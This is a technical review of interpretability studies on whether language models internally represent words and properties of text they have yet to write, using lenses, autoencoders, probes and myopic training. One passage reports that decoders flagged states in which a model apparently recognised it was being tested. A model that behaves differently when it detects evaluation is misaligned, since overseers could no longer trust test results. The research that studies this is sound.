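One experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that something in the model does change near layer 38. The team replaced a country's name with a blend of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In early layers, the state moved gradually from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country, then switched abruptly to the other.

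Arithmetic gave a more direct check on the order of the readings. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens's top-ranked token on Claude Opus 4.5 was 21 around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. The team then changed each value without using the lens, by adding the difference between average states from other sums. Changing 21 altered the answer only around layer 71, changing 42 did so around layer 79, and changing 49 did so only near the end.

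### Exchanging one word for another

The lens also gives experimenters a way to replace one word with another inside the model. They measure how strongly the state points along the J-lens vectors for the two words, exchange the two strengths and leave the rest of the state alone:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the two vectors, c holds their two strengths, and σ swaps the strengths. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" with "ant" at every position changed the answer from 8 to 6.

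On 50 two-step questions, such exchanges produced the answer that fitted the new word in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These results would be less impressive if the vector for the intermediate word already contained part of the answer. The vector for spider might contain some of the answer 8, or France and Paris might share a general French direction, so that exchanging the country would also exchange the capital. The linear relation maps gave some support to this concern, because the part that depended on the country worked for both its capital and its largest city. But exchanging the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging the answer directly, which suggests that later layers compute the answer from the intermediate word.

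The J-lens captures only a small part of the state's information about a word, but that part has most of the effect on the answer. The team built a separate direction for each intermediate concept from average states, then split it into a combination of up to 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the team prevented the remainder from altering the J-lens part in later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%.

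Success also depends on the kind of word. In a test of 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, exchanges worked in 76 of 192 trials. They worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and none of 48 with numbers. The model may represent small numbers in a form that doesn't match their tokens.

A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the model's current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the language's name for another in the model's intermediate states. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French", the model named the wrong language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, even though "Spanish" was just as visible in the readout as in the other tasks.

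When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke its lines at about the right place, but no line length appeared in the J-lens readout. Numbers appeared only when the prompt contained a question that required the count. So the model may have information that does not appear in the readout.

### Words the model has yet to write

Two of the experiments concern words that the model writes only later. In the first, the user told the model to pick an item from a category but not reveal it yet. While Sonnet 4.5 was processing this request, the item it eventually named was already at or near the top of the readout. In the base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant, it usually wasn't. The test used only seven prompts.

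The second example is a rhyming couplet that begins "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the J-lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the team replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light".

The change in the final word is unsurprising, because the exchange directly promotes "light". The change from "coming" to "morning" is more informative, because it comes before the rhyme and suits the new ending. Gurnee and colleagues interpret it as evidence of planning. But the vector for "light" may also promote related words such as "morning", whether or not the model is preparing a rhyme, and one couplet cannot rule this out.

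The J-lens often shows related words that are not especially likely to come next. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the readout included whale, submarine and ocean. When the model read 80-word lists from a single category, nearly all the words appeared in the top 25 of at least one layer within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model more likely recognized the category than predicted those words, though someone who saw a word in the readout and then found it in the list 30 positions later might think the model had predicted it.

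### Short horizons and sparse concepts

Since the J-lens averages over all later positions, it matters which ones contribute most. Yan and colleagues measured this with what they call Jacobian energy:

E(i, j) = ‖∂h(L, j) / ∂h(ℓ, i)‖²

Energy is the overall size of the effect that a state at position i has on the final state at position j. In Qwen3-8B, a small fraction of position pairs had most of the energy, and this concentration increased with depth. The strongest pairs fell into two groups, which Yan and colleagues call short horizons and sparse concepts. In short horizons, j was equal or very close to i, so the effect reached the next few words at most. In sparse concepts, particular positions influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones, although energy measures only the size of an effect and not its content.

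To see how much each group contributes, they rebuilt the lens from selected pairs and tested it on the six prompt sets. The second column below gives the average number of consecutive final layers whose top word was the true next token. The third gives the average number of layer-position combinations where the intermediate word was in the top ten.

| Pairs in the average | Next token | Intermediate word |
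|---|---|---|
| All | 0.94 | 18.71 |
| Strongest 20% | 1.00 | 22.14 |
| Strongest 1% | 0.98 | 16.45 |
| Same position only | 1.00 | 17.07 |
| Later positions only | 0.63 | 15.02 |

Keeping only the strongest 20% of pairs improved the lens overall, though not on two-step questions. A lens with no access to later positions still found intermediate words about 91% as often as the full version. Gurnee and colleagues likewise report that their qualitative results hold for a version that measures effects on the current position only. So a word may appear in the J-lens because of its effect on the current prediction and have little to do with later text.

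Yan and colleagues had expected the same-position pairs to carry next-token predictions and the others to carry concepts, but removing either group made intermediate words harder to find. They describe the work as in progress. It covers one model and uses lenses built from 200 examples, so small differences between the rows may not mean much.

Gurnee and colleagues average over sequences of 128 tokens, so their matrices don't directly measure effects between tokens more than 127 positions apart. The method is also linear, so it describes small changes better than large ones, such as completely exchanging two words.

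The J-lens also outputs a plain list, so a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are connected. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader. The J-lens is therefore better for suggesting what a model might be representing than for proving it. An experiment such as an exchange can then test the suggestion.

### Concepts of more than one token

The J-lens has one vector per vocabulary token, so it can show "black" but not "blackmail" if the model splits that word in two. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that led up to it. The team averaged the states at the ends of those passages and compared that average with the averages for other words. This lens could read "blackmail", and its accuracy stayed roughly constant for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens became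 much less accurate for longer ones. But because the template lens learns from what tends to come next, it sometimes skipped to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) presents the Concept Lens, which does not need a fixed word list. In one example, the model must identify a black hole before it can name the event horizon, and the J-lens ranks "black" eighth. The Concept Lens gives the model the original prompt and has it complete promising first tokens, such as "black", into full phrases. It then inserts each phrase into an unrelated prompt, extracts the state the phrase produces there, and compares that state with the one under study.

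Across five models and 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts, this method ranked the right concept in the top ten for 36.6% of prompts when it started from the J-lens, and 54.5% when it started from the R-lens, another token-level lens. The template lens did so for 21.7%. When the team added the right concept to the candidates, the success rate rose to between 80% and 99%, so most failures occurred because the right concept was missing from the candidates.

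The proposal step is weak evidence about the state because the model can work out the concept from the prompt. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the model completed the phrase correctly 89.9% of the time. Evidence that the state contains the concept has to come from the comparison step or from interventions. Gong and colleagues found that replacing one concept's vector with another's moved the models' answers in the expected direction.

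### Decoders that answer in sentences

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a state in ordinary prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models. The verbalizer receives a state and writes a description, and the reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the state:

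h → verbalizer → text → reconstructor → ĥ

The closer ĥ is to h, the higher the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both models together on this score with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. No human has to label the states. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions were uninformative at first and became more informative as reconstruction improved.

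NLA descriptions can reflect text that the model has yet to write. The NLA study's findings on Claude Opus 4.6 include four claims about how the model planned a couplet whose second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Gurnee and colleagues had an automated investigator assess these claims using either NLA descriptions or J-lens readouts from a single layer. The investigator did about as well on the couplet with J-lens readouts as with NLA descriptions. But the correct answers came from the NLA study, so this result is stronger evidence that the methods agree than that either is right.

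Gurnee and colleagues' phrase decoder, the oracle lens, describes a state of Haiku 4.5 in ten short phrases. At most positions, the phrases were continuations of the text. Partway through a line of code that began "for k", for instance, one phrase contained most of the rest of the line. At full stops, line breaks and similar boundaries, the phrases often commented on the situation instead. A decoder may therefore return a mixture of coming words and general commentary at such boundaries, including the line break after "night" in the soldier couplet.

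The main risk with these methods is that the decoder invents details. A high reconstruction score doesn't rule this out, because an NLA's two models train together. The verbalizer could learn to mention dogs for a certain kind of state, and the reconstructor could learn that "dogs" signals that kind of state, even if the state has nothing to do with dogs. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that even an implausible description, such as one that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe, can't simply be called false, because nobody knows everything the state represents. The oracle lens reduces the risk by training its reconstructor first and then freezing it, but recovers much less of the state.

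Researchers can also check whether descriptions change as expected when the prompt changes. The NLA study looked for states whose descriptions implied that the model knew it was being tested. Rewriting the test prompts to look more like ordinary use made such descriptions less common. Gurnee and colleagues repeated the check with a J-lens score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation". The score fell on all 11 sets of prompts, and clearly on eight.

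They then compared the two methods on the same states. The NLA method had flagged 198 of roughly 94,000 positions in Opus 4.6 transcripts. A flagged position had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one about 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is good evidence that most of the NLA findings are not confabulations by its verbalizer, since the J-lens does not use one.

The NLA and the J-lens gave different results for a user who wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning and received a reply in Russian. The NLA's output indicated that the model represented the user as Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The J-lens showed no specifically Russian words at those early positions. It may have missed information that no single token expresses, or the verbalizer's output may have been a guess that happened to help the reconstructor.

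## How far ahead the readable information reaches

The Future Lens experiments stopped at N=3, the fourth upcoming token. Later studies looked further ahead, and some tried to decode a property of an entire response, such as its length or topic, before the model had written any of it. Individual tokens usually become hard to decode more than a few positions ahead, though broad properties can be decoded from much further away. But a prompt often determines the length or topic of its answer, so a long-range signal may reflect the prompt rather than anything the model has prepared.

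### Eight tokens into a chain of thought

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, tried to decode the next eight tokens from states in a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Their decoder, Tele-Lens, puts a small trained network between the hidden state and the model's own unembedding U:

scores(i+δ) = GeLU((h(ℓ, i) + e(δ)) · A) · B · U

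The trained vector e(δ) marks how many tokens ahead to predict. The map A shrinks the state to 256 numbers, GeLU applies a simple non-linear function, and the map B expands the result back to full size.

Xu and colleagues used 12 tasks and two main models. Qwen3-32B is a general reasoning model. They trained the other, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on these tasks with reinforcement learning. Its chains of thought were more regular than those of the Qwen3 models and roughly a tenth as long, so the team treats its results as an upper bound.

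A prediction counted as correct if the true token was among the decoder's top five, a more lenient rule than that of Future Lens, which accepted only the top token. In the 7B model, accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then generally declined. The model is trained to predict the first of those two tokens.

The decline was especially clear on MMLU and GPQA, which mostly test knowledge. Accuracy lasted longer on Parity, which asks whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times, and on Cycle, which asks whether two points belong to the same loop. The chains of thought for Parity and Cycle follow a fixed pattern, so the format makes many upcoming tokens predictable. In Qwen3-32B, accuracy was much lower on all tasks, with a particularly large drop on Parity and Cycle.

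On ordinary text, the signal fades within the same range. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used linear probes on three models with text from the Pile and found that top-five accuracy fell steadily with distance. Eight tokens ahead, accuracy at every layer overlapped with that of a unigram baseline, which predicts tokens only from how common they are.

### Mutual information between early and later states

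A probe's accuracy depends partly on the probe. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoided training one and instead estimated the mutual information between a model's early and later states. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values. Suppose A and B each take two equally likely values. If they always match, each of the two matching pairs has probability 1/2 and contributes 1/2 × log₂(2) = 1/2 bit, so the total is 1 bit. If they are independent, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the total is 0 bits.

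Hidden states contain too many numbers to estimate these probabilities by counting, so the team compressed them with a VQ-VAE (vector-quantized variational autoencoder). An encoder network turns a set of states into one vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a limited codebook, and a decoder network is trained to rebuild the original states from that entry. The entry's number becomes the code for the set.

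One code represented the states at all positions of the text so far, in every layer except the last. Another represented the final-layer state that produces a particular later token. The team counted how often each pair of codes occurred together, calculated the mutual information from these counts, and divided it by the largest value in the same experiment. The resulting values can be used to compare distances within a task, but not absolute amounts across tasks.

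Models with the architecture of GPT-3 Small were trained on each kind of data. One dataset came from a context-free grammar, a set of nested rules that generates sentences in an artificial language. On this dataset, the mutual information was highest for the next token and dropped to about a fifth of that value by ten tokens later. A larger model with 0.3 billion parameters showed the same rapid decline.

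The result was different for path finding, where the prompt listed a graph's connections in random order and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. When the path had four nodes, the early states contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first. With six nodes, the amount of information stayed fairly high across all four intermediate nodes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may partly work backwards from the goal.

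However, the prompt could also explain this result, because the last intermediate node must be connected to the goal and the list of connections leaves only a few candidates. More generally, if a model always picks its most likely token, the text so far determines every later state, and the uncompressed early states would contain complete information about all of them. The decay therefore depends on what the compression keeps as well as on the model. The team uses mutual information only to compare conditions, not as a direct measure of planning.

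### Paths the model did not take

Each graph had two correct paths and one incorrect decoy. These paths shared no nodes that could explain a correlation between them. For the problems the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divided the information about the unused correct path by the information about the decoy.

| Nodes in path | Training | Unused path / decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
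| 4 | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the early states distinguished a valid alternative from a decoy, although much less clearly on the longer paths. This doesn't show that the model compared the two correct paths before choosing one. The prompt contains both, and a model could encode which nodes lead to the goal without comparing the paths.

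*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) shows that a decoder can easily appear to find a path the model did not take. Gemma-4-31B-it received text descriptions of graphs with two possible first moves, A and B, and had to answer with the better one. Sion tested whether a decoder could identify the node two steps along the path not chosen, using the model's state just before the answer.

In an early design, the target was the end of the untaken path. In all 300 pilot graphs, this node also had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a decoder could have succeeded by finding the smallest number.

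With the new target, Sion tested the decoder on 293 pairs of related graphs and counted a pair as a success only if the decoder was right on both graphs. It succeeded on 2.0% of pairs, compared with 19.5% for a baseline that used simple text features and the model's choice. Later checks showed that the decoder could not reliably identify even nodes named in the prompt, so its failure revealed little about the model.

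An improved decoder, which also used the model's states at the node names, succeeded on 68.8% of pairs in a development set. The decoder could have identified the node on the untaken path by elimination, so this result doesn't show that the model represented that path. Only two nodes were at the relevant depth, one on each path, and a control that identified the node on the chosen path and then picked the other succeeded on 81.8% of pairs.

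To rule this out, Sion gave the untaken branch two continuations, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and made pairs of graphs in which the two continuations swapped roles. Within each pair, the model's choice, the candidate names and the hidden states at those names were identical. A decoder with only this information would have to give the same answer for both graphs, so it could be right on at most one.

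In this repaired test, the decoder was right 52.1% of the time, against 50% by chance (p = 0.18). The decoder was not simply too weak to find anything, because it identified the first node on the chosen path from 12 candidates with 88.6% accuracy and that path's correct continuation with 75.6% accuracy.

Accuracy on the untaken path rose to 70.3% when the differing lines came earlier in the prompt, so that the states at the candidate names could also differ. Some information about the alternative may therefore be spread across the prompt's states without being decodable from the final state alone. This would also fit the mutual-information results, which drew on all the early states. But the experiment was exploratory and covered one model, and failing to detect an untaken path does not prove that the model does not represent it.

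### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, asked what a probe could predict about a response from the states on the prompt. They chose six properties:

- the number of tokens in the response
- the number of steps in a mathematical solution
- which of four animals the model would introduce into a story
- which of five options it would choose after explaining its reasoning
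- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a statement would match the truth

The team trained probes with one hidden layer on four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and on their base versions. The predicted lengths and numbers of steps correlated strongly with the actual ones for the instruction-tuned models and less strongly for the base models. On the other four properties, the probes scored clearly above random guessing (about 25% for animals and 20% for the five options) for both kinds of model.

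The probes also did better than the baseline when trained on one dataset and tested on another for the same task, such as two different sets of mathematics problems. Within each model family, larger models generally gave better results. When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did much worse than the probes. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most instruction-tuned models did only slightly better.

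When predicting animals and answer correctness, probe accuracy was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues interpret this as an initial overview, followed by more local writing and then a clearer plan. But they reused the probes they had trained on prompt states, so the fall could instead mean that states in the middle of a response encode the same property differently.

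Dong and colleagues say in their plain-language summary that models create "secret blueprints" before they write, although the paper leaves open whether these representations influence the output. Predicting features of the output better than chance is weak evidence for such a blueprint, because the prompt itself gives clues. A broad question tends to get a long answer, and a person who read the five options could often guess which one the model would choose.

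Xu and colleagues' results on final answers support this more cautious interpretation. On CommonsenseQA and MMLU, Tele-Lens could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the chain of thought. But on almost all tasks, these early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. They seem to reflect an initial guess based on the question rather than reasoning the model had completed in advance.

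Parity shows the contrast more clearly because a first impression of the digits doesn't help predict the answer. When the 7B model had one digit left to count, the decoder gave the correct answer a probability of 51%, about the same as guessing. After the model counted that digit, the probability rose to 97%. The digit was already in the prompt, so looking one step ahead would have been enough to get the answer.

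### How much text remains

Response length is a useful test case because researchers can measure it exactly and compare a probe with simple alternatives. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, using seven datasets. One probe predicted the total response length from the last state of the prompt. On the five natural-language datasets, its average error was between 57% and 88% of the error from always guessing the median length.

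For Llama on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the team also measured how much of this improvement could be explained by simple features of the prompt.

| Prediction of total length | Average error (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Median length for every prompt | 58.7 |
| Prompt length and word frequencies | 50.5 |
| Linear probe on the last prompt state | 42.3 |
| Median of other responses to the same prompt | 34.8 |

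Simple text features achieved half of the probe's improvement over the median. The other half may come from properties of the question that word counts miss, such as its difficulty, so it isn't necessarily evidence of a plan. The last row is a practical limit for predictors that use only the prompt, because the model samples its tokens at random and its response length varies even when the prompt stays the same.

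Two artificial datasets show that a low error can be misleading. In one, the model had to count down from a given number to zero, so the prompt fixed the length of the response. The average error for Llama was 5.3 tokens, compared with 150.2 for the median baseline. A probe could achieve the low error by detecting the number in the prompt.

Merzouk and colleagues trained another probe to estimate the remaining length at every position in the response. They compared it with a countdown that took the first probe's estimate and subtracted one for each token. The new probe's average error was lower than the countdown's by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on GSM8K, the new probe's average error was 36.6 tokens, compared with 44.0 for the countdown. The states therefore often contain updated information about length as the response develops.

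The estimated remaining length can also rise. When Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens, compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The model may have represented the extra work to come, but the probe may also have learned that "Wait" tends to appear when much text remains. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

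When the team added the probe's direction to Llama's states at layer 24, the average response length changed from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the sign and strength. They did not test random directions for comparison. They note that the result doesn't show that the model normally uses this estimate, so they avoid calling it a plan.

*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports similar findings for the number of reasoning tokens, mainly in Qwen models. A linear probe could predict this number from the question, and changing the size of certain direction vectors altered it. Xu and colleagues, however, found that early states predicted reasoning length poorly on most of their tasks. Parity, where the reasoning grows with the length of the input, was one of two exceptions. Predictions were unreliable on Cycle, where reasoning length depends on the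 route between two points rather than on input size.

### The next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, used two decoders to try to recover the content of a whole paragraph from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's states at the line break before it. The continuation decoder transplants the states from every layer into an otherwise blank prompt and lets the model generate text from there. The embedding decoder uses a trained linear map to convert the states into a vector that SONAR, a separate system, can turn into text.

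The team compared the decoded text with the model's actual paragraph using the cosine similarity between their text embeddings. A value of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction.

| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 |
| Continuation decoder | 0.43 |
| Blank prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Embedding decoder | 0.55 |
| New paragraph written from the full context | 0.82 |

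The states were therefore about as informative as the first five tokens of the paragraph. When a language model graded the texts, the embedding decoder's output was in at least a related subject area 76% of the time, compared with 43% for the continuation decoder. But it matched details with some supporting facts only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the continuation decoder.

None of the weaker baselines had access to the earlier text. A predictor that used only the user's question might also identify the general subject of the next paragraph, so the five-token comparison shows how much the states reveal about that paragraph but not whether the model has planned that paragraph. Results for an entire response were weaker. A linear map from the states after the prompt recovered an outline whose subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases and whose details matched at least minimally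 in 24%.

Pochinkov and colleagues also tested when the next topic becomes decodable, using Gemma-2-9B and 20 pairs of topics. Before the paragraph break, text from the continuation decoder had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second topic. The similarity rose to 0.48 at the break and to 0.65 just after it. The model seems to gather this information mainly when it is about to start the new paragraph.

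In a related experiment, the prompt named both topics in advance, asking for a paragraph on cleaning a house and then one on, for example, monster trucks. The model can retrieve either topic through attention when needed, as it can with the earlier parts of a rare name, so failing to decode a topic from one position does not mean the model has lost access to it.

### Events in a story

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, removed differences between prompts by giving four models the same instruction, "Write a long story". They collected 500 stories from each model. A language model then identified 23,355 main events, about 12 per story, and labeled each as a change within a character, between characters or in the world around them. An event could have several labels. In a check of 30 stories, at least two of the three human annotators accepted 92% of the events.

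At the end of each event, linear probes predicted the labels of later events. Their score is average precision, which measures how well a probe ranks events that have a label above those that don't. The table gives the scores for the next event, averaged over the three labels, and the distances at which the probes significantly beat a constant guess.

| Model | Probe score | Gain over constant guess | Gain over best main text predictor | Events ahead that beat a constant guess |
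|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.701 | 0.229 | 0.090 | 1–5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.643 | 0.213 | 0.041 | 1–7 and 9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.754 | 0.282 | 0.081 | 1–9 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 0.656 | 0.190 | 0.081 | 1–4 and 6 |

In every model, probes on the hidden states can predict events at least four ahead better than a constant guess does, a distance that can cover several paragraphs. The story so far also contains clues to later events, so Jung and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a separate model's embeddings of the same text. The hidden states beat both main versions of this text predictor for the next event, but had no reliable advantage in any model from the second event onwards.

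The longer range may therefore reflect regularities in stories that can be detected just as well from the text. A story about a quarrel so far is likely to contain more changes between characters, whether or not the model has computed any of them in advance. The next-event advantage is more interesting, although a better text predictor might reduce it.

In steering tests on OLMo, adding the direction for changes between characters increased the share of such events at the two highest strengths, and subtracting it reduced their share, with some loss of quality. A smaller trial with Gemma did not give comparable control, even though Gemma's events were the easiest to decode.

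### What a baseline must include

Comparing a probe with a constant guess, such as the median length or the most common label, shows only whether the probe has found any information. To show that the hidden state adds information beyond the text, researchers also need to compare the probe with a predictor that uses the prompt and everything the model has written so far. This predictor should have the same targets and training examples as the probe, and comparable capacity. If the target concerns an option the model rejected, the predictor should also receive the chosen option and the list of candidates, because it may be able to infer the target by elimination.

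A probe can clearly improve on a baseline for one property of a model's responses but not for another. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether an answer would be correct only 2.4 percentage points better than the strongest prompt baseline, a difference within the noise. It predicted whether the model would refuse or invent an answer 7.4 points better than a baseline based on word frequencies. The paper attributes this contrast to refusal being a decision the model makes, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not represent.

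Negative results also need a baseline. Sion required the decoder to find something known to be present, such as a node on the chosen path, before interpreting its failure to find nodes on the untaken path. Repeated sampling, as in the length experiments, shows how much of the remaining error no predictor could avoid.

The model computes its hidden states entirely from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text predictor could match any probe, for example by running a copy of the same model. If a probe beats even a very good text baseline, the model has already made the information more accessible than it was in the text. This result doesn't show that the information was missing from the text or that later words depend on the hidden state.

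### Replacing the state at the end of the prompt

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested this dependence for the animal stories. They point out that a probe could predict many future tokens if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the task requires no plan.

They first repeated the probing experiment. Each prompt contained the opening sentence of a story and an instruction to add one sentence introducing a new animal. Their probe used the last state of the prompt to predict which of the four most common animals would appear. The probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.6 and 0.7 at nearly every layer of Llama-3-8B, similar to the original result. Scores were close to 0.6 for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B and below 0.5 for the other Qwen3 models.

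They then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal and patched the second prompt's last-token states into the first at every layer. This forced the next token to be the one that followed the second prompt, and all later tokens could attend to the replaced states. If those states determined the animal, the model should have switched to the second prompt's animal. Every model tested did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal did not change.

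The original opening sentence was still available at the earlier positions, and the models probably kept using it. A probe at the last token could therefore predict the animal from information about the story, even though the model did not rely on that position to choose the animal.

The experiment does not exclude a plan spread over several positions, because patching only one of them would leave the rest of the plan intact. Llama-3-8B, the only model that both teams tested, also responded to the patching more often than the other models. But Hanna and Ameisen found little sign in the stories that the models were preparing for a particular animal. For example, in one continuation "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but that description would fit many other animals.

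## Why next-token training leaves information about the future

Training scores a language model only on how well it predicts the next token, yet its hidden states often contain information about later ones. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes features at one position because they will be useful at later positions, even though they don't help with the current prediction. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only features that help with the current prediction, and these happen to be useful later too.

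Suppose a model has read "Madison Square Garden is located in". A feature for New York City at "in" would be a breadcrumb, because it helps the model predict "New" and remains available one position later to help predict "York". If the model had already worked out the location at "Garden", that would look more like pre-caching, because the location does little to help predict the next word, "is". The attributes that build up at the last token of a name could likewise be breadcrumbs or pre-caching.

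### How a later error changes earlier computation

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it transforms its inputs. Let ℓᵢ be the loss at position i, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct next token. Let θᵢ stand for the weights as the model uses them at position i. Every position has the same weights, but separate labels show where a change has its effect. Attention carries information forward, so each loss depends on the weights at its own position and at all earlier ones:

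total loss = ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂) + … + ℓₙ(θ₁, …, θₙ)

Training repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers this total fastest, which it finds from the gradient, ∇. For a text with two positions, the gradient has three parts:

∇ℓ = ∇θ₁ ℓ₁ + ∇θ₂ ℓ₂ + ∇θ₁ ℓ₂

The terms ∇θ₁ ℓ₁ and ∇θ₂ ℓ₂ improve each position's own prediction. The term ∇θ₁ ℓ₂ improves the prediction at position 2 by changing what the model computes at position 1. For a text of any length:

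∇ℓ = Σᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓᵢ + Σᵢ Σ_{j>i} ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

The terms with j > i are the training signal for pre-caching. Each prediction concerns only one token, but training adjusts the weights for all the predictions together. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that a short-sighted training goal does not guarantee short-sighted computation.

The formula shows that a signal for pre-caching exists, but not how strong it is. Wu and colleagues measured both parts of the gradient in training checkpoints of Pythia-410M and found that the part for the current prediction was consistently larger.

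### Myopic training

To find out how much the cross-position terms matter, Wu and colleagues trained models without them. In myopic training, later positions attend to a copy of the earlier hidden states that is treated as fixed, so an error at a later position can't change how the model computes those states. If the states are still useful at later positions, breadcrumbs must be the explanation.

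Weights θ̃ are myopic if no other weights would improve the current predictions while the earlier states stay as they are:

θ̃ minimizes Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ̃, …, θ̃, θ) over all θ

In this formula, θ replaces the weights only at position i. The myopia gap is the price of the restriction:

myopia gap = lowest loss with myopic weights − lowest loss with any weights

A large gap means that a model needs pre-caching to do well on the task. A related measure, the local myopia bonus, starts from an ordinary model with weights θ*:

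local myopia bonus = maximum over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

The bonus is the improvement in current predictions when the ordinary model computes the earlier states and a different set of weights, optimized only for the current prediction, is used at the current position. A large bonus would mean that the ordinary model gives up some accuracy on the current prediction to improve later ones.

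Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training finds myopic weights under certain conditions. Real neural networks don't meet one of these conditions, strong convexity, which requires the loss to have a single lowest point. The measured gaps are therefore estimates that depend on how well each training run went.

### Ten sines

The team first built a task that makes pre-caching very useful. At each position n, the model receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The model must output:

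yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ

The answer is the current input when the switch is off, and the sum of the sines of the ten previous inputs when it is on. The sine of the current input never helps with the current answer, but may help with the next ten.

The transformers in this experiment had two layers. If every position computes its own sine in the first layer, attention in the second layer only has to add up ten of these values. Otherwise, the second layer has to collect ten raw inputs and compute a complicated function of all of them, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

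Linear probes on the ordinary models found the pattern that early computation would produce. Before the first layer, the state correlated only with the current input. After the first layer, it also contained the sine of that input, but none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, the probes could also detect the ten earlier sines, all along a single direction, as expected if the model stored their sum. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because the correlation between x and sin(10x) is practically zero.

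The table shows the loss divided by p for each value of p, which makes the rows easier to compare. The second column is the chance that none of the next ten positions needs a given sine.

| p | Chance that a sine is never needed | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

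A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26. Myopic models barely improved on this, while ordinary models nearly solved the task. Ordinary training produced pre-caching even when nine out of ten sines were never used.

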